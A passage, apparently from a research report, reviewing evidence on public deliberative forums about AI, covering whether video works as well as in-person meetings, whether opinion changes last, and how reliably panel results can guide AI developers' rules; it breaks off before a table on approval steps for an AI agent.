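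The 2023 forum allows a rougher test for AI. If men had dominated the discussions, women's opinions should generally have moved towards men's. That happened in Spain on romantic use of chatbots, where the gap between men and women narrowed from 19 percentage points to 12. But in Brazil, men's support for humanlike chatbots rose from 60 to 63 per cent while women's fell from 53 to 49 per cent. American men and women also moved slightly apart on this subject.

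Experience with chatbots could also give some participants more influence, since the only person in a room who has used one may seem like an authority. In Germany and the United States, people who had used chatbots and people who had not generally moved towards each other's views. In Brazil and Spain, mainly those without experience changed their views on some proposals, including the use of past conversations. They may have deferred to the others, learned from them, or tried a chatbot themselves before the second survey.

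The comparisons by education include too few people with only primary education to support a conclusion about whether better-educated participants dominated. Chang and colleagues describe how this group's views differed from everyone else's, but it had only about 26 participants in Brazil, 11 in the United States and 4 in Spain.

Researchers can also look at who speaks. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) cites several studies of in-person groups in which women spoke at least as much as men. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on online deliberation, found few studies that dealt with gender. One of them suggested that text chat may help women because nobody can interrupt them, but people over 65 and people who were not white participated less. The Stanford platform's queue also limits interruptions, and its prompts encourage quiet people to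 speak.

Equal speaking time would not make everyone equally persuasive. Gelauff and colleagues found that people who spoke more often on the Stanford platform also tended to make contributions that GPT-4 rated more highly, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. Preparation may narrow or widen such gaps. In Li and colleagues' experiment, written reflection mainly raised the scores of people near the top of the range, while the questioning chatbot raised scores at every level.

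## Whether video works as well as meeting in person

All the company forums on AI took place by video, but much of the evidence on how deliberation affects opinions, including the experiments in New Haven and Tanzania, comes from in-person meetings. If people deliberate less well by video, that evidence may not apply to the forums.

### Early comparisons

Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar tried to compare online and in-person deliberation using their voice-based online poll on American foreign policy and its in-person counterpart in Philadelphia. But the online groups met over four weeks, which would be hard for people who had to travel, so the two polls differed in schedule as well as medium.

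The question became urgent in 2020, when the pandemic stopped citizens' assemblies from meeting in person. *Disrupting deliberation* (King and Smith, 2024) describes how this forced their organisers to rethink how they worked. In *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (2023), the developers of the Stanford platform reported that its participants were about as satisfied as people at in-person events that had a comparable topic and range of participants.

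This is weak evidence because the developers were assessing their own platform and nobody had randomly assigned people to meet by video or in person. People who agree to travel and stay in a hotel may be keener than those who agree to log on from home, and people who disliked the online event could leave with one click and never fill in the final survey.

### Three formats in Finland

The best evidence comes from a deliberative poll that Finnish researchers held over two weekends in November 2023, with each participant attending one of them. The researchers invited 30,000 people at random, of whom 2,333 volunteered (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*). They drew a sample that roughly matched the population by gender, age, education, language and electoral district, and 671 people took part.

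They then randomly divided the participants between three formats:

- 200 people met at a hotel in Helsinki, in groups with trained moderators;
- 234 people met on Zoom, with the same team of moderators;
- 237 people met on the Stanford platform, which has no human moderator.

On the Stanford platform, people meet by video instead of in a hotel, and software replaces the moderator. Having three formats helps separate the effects of these two changes. Comparing the hotel with Zoom shows the effect of video alone, and comparing Zoom with the platform shows the effect of replacing the moderator, although other features of the software, such as its queue, may also contribute.

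All three formats used groups of about ten, the same briefing and the same nine experts. The topics were four citizens' initiatives, which are proposals that need 50,000 signatures to go to the Finnish parliament. The table shows the average ratings across all participants, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Initiative | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of supervised rooms for drug users | 5.5 | 6.2 |
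| Legalise cannabis, with age limits | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable by adjusting the tax | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Abolish a tax on diesel vehicles | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Participants also learned a lot. The share of correct answers to eight factual questions rose from 30 to 56 per cent.

Opinions moved in the same direction in all three formats, according to *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* by Sitra, a Finnish public fund that helped pay for the event. Backström, Grönlund and colleagues report in *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues* that the amounts of opinion change and learning were also similar, and that opinions became less polarised in every format.

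Participants did not enjoy the three formats equally, though.

| | Hotel with moderator | Zoom with moderator | Stanford platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied | 70% | 46% | 39% |
| Fairly satisfied | 25% | 47% | 45% |
| Very or fairly satisfied (before rounding) | 95% | 93% | 83% |

Video seems to have made fewer people enthusiastic. The top row shows a large drop between the hotel and Zoom, which had the same moderators, and a smaller drop between Zoom and the platform. The bottom row suggests that removing the human moderator, rather than using video, left more people less than moderately satisfied. A free hotel stay with meals may explain some of the enthusiasm in Helsinki.

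Participants at the hotel also rated the quality of the discussion more highly and came to understand other people's perspectives better. Most ratings were lowest on the platform, although Grönlund and colleagues stress that they were very positive in every format. The team reported a highly significant difference in overall satisfaction (p < 0.001), which contradicts Grönlund's comment, quoted by Sitra, that the format did not seem to affect participants' experience significantly.

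The platform's satisfaction figure may also be too high. Gelauff and colleagues count 266 people whom the software assigned to a room in the Finnish event, 29 more than the report includes. Most of those 29 probably left before the final survey. If none of them was satisfied, the satisfied share would fall from 83 to 74 per cent. The hotel and Zoom groups may have lost people too, so the correction might not widen the difference between the formats.

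### Why similar results do not prove that the formats are equivalent

The Finnish experiment was large for its kind, but a rough calculation shows how big a difference between the formats it could have missed.

In the 2023 chatbot forum, individual changes on the 0 to 10 scale had a standard deviation of about 3 points, judging by how large an effect had to be to reach significance. If the Finns varied as much, the standard error of the difference between the hotel and Zoom groups would be:

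*standard error = 3 × √(1/200 + 1/234) ≈ 0.29*

A difference between the two formats would then have to exceed about 0.57 points (1.96 × 0.29) to be statistically significant. The average rating for legalising cannabis rose by only 1.2 points in total. If the true rise were 1.4 points in person and 1.0 on Zoom, an experiment of this size would miss the difference about seven times in ten.

To show that two formats are equivalent, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then rule out anything larger. If they choose half a point, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows three results the Finnish experiment could have produced for a single initiative, under the same assumptions.

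| Difference found | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.48 to 0.48 | The formats are equivalent to within half a point |
| 0.2 | −0.28 to 0.68 | Uncertain: neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 0.7 | 0.22 to 1.18 | The formats differ |

The experiment could have shown equivalence only if the difference it found was almost exactly zero. It would have needed about 600 people in each format to have an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence if the formats really are equal. It probably needed even more, because people in the same room influence each other, so each adds less independent information.

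The study's imprecision matters more because the researchers expected to find no difference. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, an abstract for the study, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues hypothesised that changes in opinion and knowledge would be the same in all three formats. An imprecise study is more likely to miss a real difference, and so to appear to confirm that prediction. Fishkin and Alice Siu, who co-wrote the abstract, both helped to create the Stanford platform. The eight people who wrote the main Finnish report did not design the platform, which makes theirs the most independent of the studies that compare it with meeting in person.

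Everyone in the Finnish experiment also received the same briefing and could hear the same experts. If these caused most of the change, the results would be similar in all three formats even if the discussions on video were much worse. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a whole deliberative poll works about as well by video as in person, but it is weaker evidence that the discussions do.

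Online discussion seems to have some effect of its own. Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) randomly assigned several hundred constituents of two US senators to discuss immigration reform online, deliberate about it individually, or only receive information about it. On several measures, those who discussed it with others benefited more. No groups met in person, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have helped more than online discussion.

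### A British comparison on AI

The Finnish topics were drugs and fuel, which most people have argued about before. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has compared the formats on a topic closer to those of the company forums. Between July and November 2025 it held 36 workshops on AI in public services, half online and half in person in Newcastle, Birmingham and London. Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* reports that it randomly assigned 280 people to the workshops. Both formats used the same facilitators and materials, and the workshops lasted three and a half hours.

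Participants enjoyed the in-person workshops slightly more, with an average score of 9.26 out of 10 compared with 8.75 online. Nesta found no significant difference between the two formats in participants' ratings of the discussion's quality or effectiveness, or in how much their attitudes to AI changed.

The quality ratings are not very informative because they averaged 4.76 out of 5, which left almost no room for one format to score higher than the other. Nesta acknowledges this, and that its data do not prove the formats identical. But it argues that the experiment could detect a half-point difference in enjoyment, so any difference it missed on other measures is probably smaller.

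The formats could still differ in how much they change attitudes, which moved by an average of only 0.39 points on a five-point scale. If attitudes had moved by 0.5 points in one format and 0.3 in the other, the difference would be less than half as large as the difference in enjoyment, yet one format would have changed attitudes by two-thirds more than the other. Nesta also has a commercial interest in the result, because it used its own platform, Zeitgeist, in all the workshops and invites organisations to commission it for similar work.

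Even so, the British and Finnish experiments both found that opinions changed similarly by video and in person, and that people preferred to meet in person. Video therefore seems unlikely to be far worse, at least where connections are good. The Finnish comparison is more relevant to the company forums, which have no human moderators, because every British workshop had a facilitator.

### Hearing people without seeing them

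Reul and colleagues ran a harder test of the technology in Nepal in May 2025, randomly assigning people to discuss agricultural policy either in person or on the Stanford platform. The 268 online participants could hear but not see each other during their 90-minute session. Audio needs much less bandwidth than video, which helps when connections are weak.

Gelauff and colleagues say the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in Nepal, which allows for some differences between the formats. Gelauff, who leads the platform's development, is also an author of the Nepalese study. The platform's final phase also differed from the usual one. The result is encouraging for organisers in places with poor internet access, but it concerns voice calls rather than video. A short session may also favour the online format, because people who meet in person have less time to get to know each other.

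A trial in the London borough of Camden gives some evidence of what people miss when they can't see each other. The think tank Demos recruited 41 residents, randomly selected to reflect the local population, for three online sessions on adult social care. They met partly on Zoom and partly in audio-only rooms on a platform called PSi. The organisers wondered whether people would speak more freely if nobody could see them.

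Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that audio alone did not seem to make the difference. Several participants said they would have preferred to see each other. Starting on video helped them remember who was speaking when they moved to the audio rooms.

Demos also tried discussions without a human facilitator, in which the software prompted people who had not spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. In each session, between 83 and 93 per cent of participants felt they had opportunities to share their views, although one participant noticed that two others "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Several found these discussions too long, though they lasted only 10 to 15 minutes.

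These are one organiser's impressions of a small trial with no comparison group. They do not contradict the Nepalese result, since people can change their minds just as much in a voice call and still wish they could see who is talking. The Camden trial also suggests that a short practice discussion would be useful before a forum without moderators, especially one lasting only two or three hours.

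### What organisers and participants save

Esterling and colleagues note that an in-person event can require people to travel, find childcare and miss work. In Finland every participant received €200, but the organisers also paid for travel, hotel rooms and meals for those who met in Helsinki. Kaisa Herne, one of the project's leaders, told Sitra that the version without moderators was "considerably less expensive".

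Lower fixed costs also give organisers more choice over an event's schedule and subjects. Once they have paid to bring a national sample to one place, they have reason to fill a weekend, often with several subjects. Online, they can hold a two-hour session on a single question, or spread a longer event over several weekday evenings to suit people who work at weekends. For a company that wants advice on one feature of an AI agent, a short session may be the only affordable option.

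Video also lets people who live far apart meet. According to Democracy Without Borders (2026), 105 people from more than 60 countries and territories met by video twice a week for seven weeks in 2026 to discuss food and climate. Flying them to one city would have been expensive, and few could have stayed for seven weeks.

It is less certain that video attracts a more representative group within one country. The Finnish experiment can't show whether it does, because the organisers recruited everyone in the same way before dividing them between formats. People aged 65 to 80 made up 17 per cent of its participants but 28 per cent of the population in the age range it covered. Older people were also under-represented in the Norwegian deliberative poll on AI, held entirely online. Video may make it easier for parents and carers to attend but put off people who are unsure how to use the software.

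Video saves money mainly by avoiding travel and hotels, so organisers could hire moderators and still keep most of the savings. The 2025 industry-wide forum had about 500 participants, so with ten people in each room it would have needed about 50 moderators, or fewer if the rooms had met at different times. Training that many is feasible. Participants in Finland were more satisfied with moderated video calls than with the platform, but companies would have to weigh this against the risk that some moderators steer their groups.

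### What people lose when they stay at home

At an in-person event, people keep talking over coffee and meals. Gelauff and colleagues say that these conversations can give participants camaraderie and mutual understanding, which the researchers have not managed to reproduce online. The Finnish results are consistent with this view, since participants who met at the hotel gained more understanding of others' perspectives. But those participants also held their main sessions in person, so the experiment can't show how much the breaks contributed.

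Losing informal conversation matters less for a deliberative poll than for a citizens' assembly, whose members have to trust each other enough to negotiate a text. Informal conversation can also cause problems for a poll, because nobody checks the arguments people exchange over lunch. An organisation that wants participants to draft rules for AI together has a stronger reason to pay for at least one meeting in person.

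Attendance is a more practical concern. As in the company forums, the Finns on the Stanford platform were in their video rooms for only part of the scheduled time, an average of 3.5 of 5.8 hours. In Nepal, where there was only one session, the average was 1.2 of 1.5 hours.

Even people who stay logged in may miss parts of the discussion or be unable to speak because of a bad connection or a noisy home. These problems are likely to affect poorer participants most, because they are less able to afford fast internet or a spare room. Some participants can therefore contribute less than others even when the forum has recruited a representative sample.

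## Whether the new opinions last

Organisers of a deliberative poll usually run the second survey within hours of the last discussion. A company that bases a rule for its chatbot on the results may keep the rule for years, and in that time many participants may go back to their old opinions. Few organisers survey participants again later, and those who do have nearly always asked about subjects other than AI.

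### What it means for an opinion to last

Researchers use the word "stability" for at least four things:

- individual opinions: the same person gives a similar rating later;
- the group's change: the average stays where deliberation moved it;
- civic habits: participants continue to follow politics and vote;
- agreement between panels: a second sample of the same population, given the same materials, reaches the same conclusions.

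A poll can pass one of these tests and fail another. In this invented example, four people rate a proposal three times.

| | Before | After | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The change in the group's average has lasted in full, although Ana and Carla are back where they began. If all four had instead dropped two points after the event, the average would have returned to 4. But they would still be in the same order, and the correlation between the last two surveys would be perfect.

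Persistence concerns the group's change. As a share of the original change, it is:

*persistence = (later − before) / (after − before)*

A value of 1 means the whole change remains, and 0 means none of it does. If there is a control group, researchers should first subtract its change over the same period from each difference.

### America in One Room, 2019

The longest series of follow-up surveys comes from America in One Room, which Stanford organised with the Helena Group Foundation and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. In September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas. NORC recruited them and a control group of 844 from its probability panel. The participants discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned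 experts in plenary sessions.

Participants rated 47 proposals, and Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, classed 26 of them as extremely polarised. A proposal counted as extremely polarised if at least 15 per cent of Republicans gave it the most extreme rating possible, at least 15 per cent of Democrats gave it the opposite extreme rating, and most members of each party who took a side were on the same side as their party's extreme raters.

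Deliberation reduced polarisation on 20 of the 26 proposals, which normally means the two parties' averages moved closer together. Republican support for the most hardline immigration proposals fell by about 40 percentage points, as did Democratic support for the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

The five surveys took place before the weekend, at the end of it, in July 2020, shortly before the November election, and after the election. Only the first three included questions about the policies, so they can show what happened to those opinions over ten months but not after that.

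To follow the opinions over time, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's 26 ratings into a policy score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

*policy score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆) / 26*

Here *r* is the person's rating of a proposal if Republicans tend to favour it, or 10 minus that rating if Democrats tend to favour it. For example, someone who rates stricter immigration rules 2 and higher benefits 9 has *r* values of 2 and 1, both liberal answers.

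Over the weekend, participants moved to the left in four of the five areas and to the right on the economy. Ten months later, their scores had moved considerably back towards where they started. A statistically significant difference from the first survey remained, but it disappeared when the researchers compared participants with the control group. Participants' feelings towards the other party had also warmed over the weekend, and they reverted in a similar way.

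CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab, describes the remaining difference from the control group as small but still significant. The paper itself is the better authority, but the remaining difference was very small either way.

The score could miss lasting changes, because movements in opposite directions cancel out and a few changes might barely show among 26 ratings. It also leaves out the 21 less polarised proposals, which may be a better guide to AI, since few people have a party's position on chatbots to return to. The participants had also gone home to an unusually bitter election campaign.

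### The 28-point gap in voting

About a year after the weekend, the researchers asked both groups how they intended to vote. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Participants were also more likely to say they would vote (91 per cent, against 86 per cent of controls).

Political scientists usually find votes harder to shift than opinions on policy, so it is strange that the opinions faded while votes changed so much. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which the weekend made people more engaged with politics, and they then followed the campaign and voted in line with their own policy views.

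In July 2020, ten months after the weekend in Dallas, participants were more likely than controls to believe that their political opinions were worth listening to, and they followed the campaign more closely. They were also better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress, though they had been no better straight after the weekend. Nobody taught them this in Dallas, so they probably learned it by paying more attention to the news.

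To find out whether engagement explained the votes, the researchers used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

*indirect effect = a × b*

Here *a* is the effect of deliberation on the step and *b* is the effect of the step on voting. Suppose deliberation leads ten more people in every hundred to follow the campaign closely, and following it closely raises a person's chance of voting by 20 percentage points. The indirect effect is then 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

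Valuing one's own opinions, knowing more about politics and keeping up with the campaign all had significant indirect effects on whether people intended to vote. Only the leftward shift in policy scores over the weekend had a significant indirect effect on whether they intended to choose Biden. That effect was about two points, or six among people whose first score was between 3 and 5. When the researchers asked again after the election, keeping up with the campaign also had an indirect effect on voting for Biden.

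The extra Biden voters, at two percentage points, explain little of the 24.4-point gap between the groups. Even if all of them would otherwise have chosen Trump, the margin would grow by only four points. So engagement is a reasonable explanation for the higher turnout, but most of the difference in candidate choice remains unexplained.

The method also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the intermediate step and the vote, which is hard to believe here. Politically active friends, for example, may lead someone both to follow the campaign and to vote.

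### Were the two groups alike?

As in the 2023 chatbot forum, the people who gave up a weekend to take part may have differed from the control group from the start. Fishkin and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on five of seven general political knowledge questions, and almost none in what the groups thought of people who strongly disagreed with them. The researchers also checked that participants and controls with similar policy views did not judge the government's handling of Covid-19 differently.

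People who stayed in the study could also differ from those who dropped out. To check whether this had made the study's two groups less alike, the researchers compared the groups' initial characteristics at each survey, using only the people who had answered it. The differences in party, age, education and so on stayed about the same.

But this check would not reveal a stable lean towards Biden that participants had from the start, and the comparison of 28.2 with 3.8 points would include any such lean. The researchers therefore built a model that predicted votes in the control group from people's initial characteristics, including their party and their opinions of both candidates, and applied it to the participants. It predicted most of their votes well, and the surplus for Biden was concentrated among people with scores between 3 and 5, especially women and people without a degree.

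This suggests that the effect on some voters in the middle was real but smaller than the raw gap. A 24.4-point difference in the margin would require about 12 per cent of all participants to switch from Trump to Biden. If a third of participants were in the middle group, more than a third of that group would have had to switch.

Participants' initial characteristics cannot show whether they dropped out because of what happened later. Someone who came home enthusiastic about politics is more likely to answer another political survey than someone of the same age, party and education who forgot the weekend within a month. The follow-up would then include too many enthusiasts and make engagement seem to last better than it did.

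Public voting records offer some protection against faulty memory because they show who voted. Fishkin and colleagues repeated the mediation analysis for people whose records they could verify, and the results were essentially the same. But the records cannot show which candidate a person chose.

### The climate edition, by video

The next edition is closer to the company forums because it ran on the Stanford platform, without human moderators. In late summer 2021, 962 Americans in 104 small groups discussed climate and energy, while a control group of 661 answered the same surveys. Fishkin reports in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* that participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions. Almost all the changes were towards doing more about climate change. On many questions, Republican support rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more, and Democrats became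 more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power stations.

Both groups answered another survey in October 2022, just before the congressional elections. The main results concern whether climate change had become more important to how people voted, and they do not show how many of the 66 changes had lasted.

Taking part had no strong effect of its own on whether people wanted the Democrats to control Congress, but it tied that preference more closely to their concern about the climate. Among people who rated climate change as extremely important to their vote, participants were 10 per cent more likely than controls to favour the Democrats. Among those who rated it as unimportant, participants were 23 per cent less likely to do so. In the control group, the importance people gave to climate change made little difference to their preference once the analysis allowed for party and other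 characteristics.

Fishkin concludes that deliberation helped people connect an issue with their vote. The results for two other election issues, crime and the state of democracy, support this. The participants had not discussed them, and the link between how important people thought each issue was and how they voted was about the same in both groups.

However, people rated the importance of climate change a year after the event, so the event may have changed their ratings. If it persuaded the mildly indifferent to care, the participants who still considered climate change unimportant would be the firmest sceptics, most of whom would have opposed the Democrats anyway. This could account for much of the 23 per cent without any change in how people vote. It does not explain the 10 per cent at the other end of the scale, because newly persuaded people would probably make that group less Democratic.

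The mediation analysis has a similar weakness. It found that deliberation raised the importance people gave to climate change partly by increasing their worry, accurate beliefs and knowledge about it. But in some versions of the analysis, the researchers measured worry in the same late survey as importance, and people who worry about climate change will naturally say it matters. The indirect effects on preferences for Congress were less consistent, appearing in only three of six versions.

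The 2022 survey is therefore fairly good evidence that a video discussion can affect what people care about a year later. It is much weaker evidence of whether they still support the policies they endorsed, which a company would need to know before relying on the results of an old forum.

### Three months after a weekend on elections

The edition on democratic reform, also held on the Stanford platform, provides evidence on particular proposals. About three months afterwards, the organisers surveyed its more than 500 participants and a control group. The table shows support for some of the proposals and statements in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, and how much of each change persisted, calculated from the percentages. The control group's change has not been subtracted from any of the figures.

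| | Before | After | Three months later | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let people register to vote online (Republicans) | 30% | 48% | 38% | 44% |
| Restore voting rights to people leaving prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| The same (Republicans) | 35% | 57% | 48% | 59% |
| Opposition to letting parties challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| The same (Republicans) | 31% | 63% | 59% | 88% |
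| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Ranked-choice voting in primaries for Congress | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" | 65% | 75% | 74% | 90% |

The lab concludes that the changes of opinion "largely persist", which slightly overstates the result. On most of these policies, about half of the change remained, much more than in 2019, when opinions reverted almost completely. Participants' belief in the value of their own opinions lasted better than most of the policy changes, which fits the idea of a civic awakening.

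Even these figures are probably too favourable. The lab chose which proposals to report, and says that all the policy changes it lists were still significant three months later compared with the control group, which would exclude any proposal on which opinion reverted completely. Readers cannot tell how many proposals are missing, because the summary has an unfilled placeholder where the link to the full comparison should be.

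If half of a change disappears every three months, about a tenth will be left after ten months, so the results of the two editions could also fit a single rate of fading. But opinions don't necessarily fade at a constant rate, and the editions also differed in subject and political circumstances.

### Young voters, and what is known about AI

The 2024 edition invited first-time voters. They met in Washington in July, and there was again a control group, according to Participedia. CDDRL's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data* (2024) reports that 430 people deliberated about energy, health care, elections, and a combined topic of "the economy, AI, and taxes".

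The organisers surveyed the participants again before and after the November election. *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, a conference abstract by Siu, reports "some persistent opinion changes". Participants remained aware of the trade-offs in using AI to moderate social media and still preferred education to regulation. They also reported more confidence in discussing complicated policies. The abstract gives no percentages, so "some" could mean most of the changes or only a few.

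This is the closest thing to a published follow-up of a deliberation on AI, and it covers only one use of the technology. None of the company forums has a published follow-up survey of its participants. Arnesen and colleagues compared Norwegian participants' opinions of AI in public services only before and after the event, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab mentions no later survey in its account of the October 2025 poll on AI regulation. It is unknown how long people's opinions about how AI should behave stay changed after deliberation.

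### Studies by other researchers

Fishkin or his Stanford colleagues helped write every report on America in One Room. Researchers elsewhere have generally found that less of the change in opinion lasts.

In June 2008 a team from Corvinus University of Budapest held a deliberative poll on unemployment and European integration in the Hungarian town of Kaposvár. *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event* (Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer, 2015) reports follow-up interviews with 90 of the 108 participants in August 2009. For comparison, the researchers also interviewed 96 people who had expressed interest in the event but had not come.

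The share of participants who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for everyone fell from 38 to 17 per cent during the weekend. A year later it was 43 per cent. Support for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53 to 80 per cent and then fell to 59. Of 20 opinions, six changed during the event and later reverted, and only three changed and stayed changed. On two of those three, the control group had moved in the same direction, so deliberation probably did not cause those two changes.

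The third was the share of tax that the European Union should distribute. Participants' average answer rose from 10 to 23 per cent and was still 19 per cent a year later, while the controls' answer hardly changed. Participants' support for open markets was about the same after a year as before the event, but support among controls had fallen, perhaps because of the financial crisis. Deliberation may have prevented a similar fall among participants, an effect that would have been missed without a control group.

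Lengyel and colleagues attribute two lasting effects out of 20 to the event. They counted results as significant at *p* < 0.1, a threshold at which 20 tests would produce about two false positives if the event had no lasting effect. But the sample was so small that an effect had to reach roughly 0.3 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 0.05 level, so the study could have missed smaller lasting effects.

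A longer process in Canada had more lasting effects. In 2012 a citizens' panel in Edmonton spent 42 hours over six Saturdays discussing energy and climate policy and writing recommendations for the city council. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* (Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane, 2018) found that opinions changed in two of five policy areas, and that both changes were still present six months later. Only 55 people stayed to the end. They started out more enthusiastic about many of the policies than Edmonton residents in general, and became more critical. Some of the lasting change may therefore be the volunteers' enthusiasm wearing off, which could have happened without any discussion. The paper also reviews the few earlier studies of long-term effects, which found little evidence that such effects occur.

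People seem to keep the knowledge they gain from deliberation longer than the opinions they form. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, participants in a Danish deliberative poll on the euro still had their new knowledge three months later. Lengyel and colleagues note that the same participants had partly returned to their original opinions.

In another Danish poll, held online in 2020, 89 people considered whether the state should offer breast cancer screening. Jensen, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening*, found that participants had kept most of what they had learned a month later. The researchers also correlated each person's answers from one survey to the next. On 11 of 14 questions, the correlation was higher between the start and end of the discussion day than between recruitment and the start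 of that day, which they take as a sign that opinions had become more stable. But answers are bound to agree more closely over a few hours than over a longer period, so the comparison is biased towards that conclusion.

In two studies of persuasion, most of the effect of a shorter conversation had faded by the follow-up. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy. This made them 0.46 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans than a control group, but the difference had shrunk to about 0.15 a week later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people five to ten months after a single conversation in which a person or an AI system tried to change their mind. The effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage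 points, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4.

Keeping half of a change for three months compares well with these results. A weekend of balanced discussion may well have a more lasting effect than one-sided persuasion, but it takes far longer, and nobody has compared the two on the same questions.

### Would another panel agree?

Even if every participant's opinion lasted, a company would still want to know whether it had heard from an unusual group. It could test this directly by drawing two samples from the same population at the same time, giving them the same briefing and comparing their conclusions.

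If half the population would support a proposal after deliberating, support in two panels of 200 people would differ by more than 10 percentage points about one time in 20, by chance alone. With 400 people in each panel, that margin falls to about 7 points. Companies should therefore not treat 48 and 54 per cent from panels of these sizes as different verdicts.

No organiser seems to have run this test on AI. The 2023 chatbot forum used the same proposals in four countries, but differences in its results may reflect real disagreement between, for example, Brazilians and Germans. Arnesen, Tai and Serban, in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, note that earlier deliberative polls made people more optimistic about AI, and examine how far this varies between groups in those four countries. The poll on AI regulation comes a little closer to the test, since it had separate national and Colorado panels,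 but these were so small that their results could differ by 15 points by chance.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) provides another hint, from text-based consultations. Participants in two rounds said before and after taking part whether the public has useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions, and the share who said yes rose every time. In a third round, support for a policy rose each time after people had evaluated its clauses one by one. The consistency is encouraging, but people who have just spent time giving their views have an obvious reason to think such views are useful. The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from the content of the discussion.

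Using data they already have, organisers of a large forum could divide the rooms at random into two halves and compare the results, as if they had held two smaller forums. This would show how much the results depend on who happened to take part and which arguments came up in their rooms. It would not show the influence of the briefing and the experts, because both halves would have had the same ones. To test that, a second team would have to write its own briefing and choose its own experts.

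### Does it matter if people change back?

Fishkin and colleagues reply that reversion is no great problem for a consultation, because its purpose is to find out what the public recommends when the issues are fresh and people have engaged with the competing arguments. They expect some reversion afterwards, as memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. They accept that it is a problem for anyone who hopes deliberation will make society more thoughtful.

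This view is reasonable, because a jury's verdict does not become wrong when the jurors forget the evidence. Lengyel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from less favourable results, and suggest that deliberation is most useful shortly before a collective decision.

The reply is strongest when the decision happens once, as in a referendum. A rule about what an AI agent may remember applies every day, mostly to people who never deliberated, and the company could change it at any time. For a rule like this, whether it matters that participants return to their earlier opinions depends on why they do.

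If participants change back merely because they have forgotten the arguments, their judgement at the end of the event is still the better guide. But forgetting the facts can't be the whole explanation, since the Danes who discussed the euro kept their knowledge and still partly changed back. Boulianne and colleagues cite another possible explanation, that deliberation can produce a temporary bandwagon effect, in which people go along with the mood of the group. If so, the survey at the end of the weekend did not record a considered judgement.

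People may also change their minds because they have learned something new, which is especially likely with AI because participants often rate products they have never used. Someone might support an agent that remembers conversations, then use one for six months and find it intrusive. The later opinion is based on experience that a briefing could not have provided, and a company would be foolish to prefer the earlier one just because it came from a deliberative poll.

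Whether the new opinions last also matters for any long-term standard built on these polls. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses opinion shifts in deliberative polls as a benchmark for judging how language models influence their users' views. If some of those shifts disappear within a year, a model that moves users in the same direction may not be bringing them closer to what they would think on reflection.

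A return to earlier opinions would overturn some results but not others. In the 2023 forum, large majorities both before and after deliberation wanted chatbots to disclose that they are bots, so that conclusion would hold even if opinions reverted completely. In Spain, support for humanlike chatbots rose from 38 to 54 per cent. If half of that change disappeared, as happened on many of the proposals about elections, support would fall to 46 per cent, short of a majority.

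A follow-up survey would cost little compared with the forum, because the organisers already know how to reach the participants and the control group. They could distinguish the possible causes of reversion by repeating the factual questions, asking whether people have used the product since, and inviting those who have changed their minds to explain why. For a rule that has been in force for several years, a new panel would be better still, with an updated briefing and some of the original proposals, worded as before.

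## How the results reach AI developers and what weight they deserve

Engineers need more than a forum's ratings to decide what to build. For example, participants in the 2025 industry-wide forum were more willing to let AI agents handle risky tasks if the user had to approve an action before the agent finalised it. A company that accepts this finding must still decide which actions need approval, what the agent does by default and who may switch the requirement off.

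### From a preference to a working rule

Suppose a user asks an agent to organise a dinner for ten colleagues. The table shows which steps would need approval under three possible rules.

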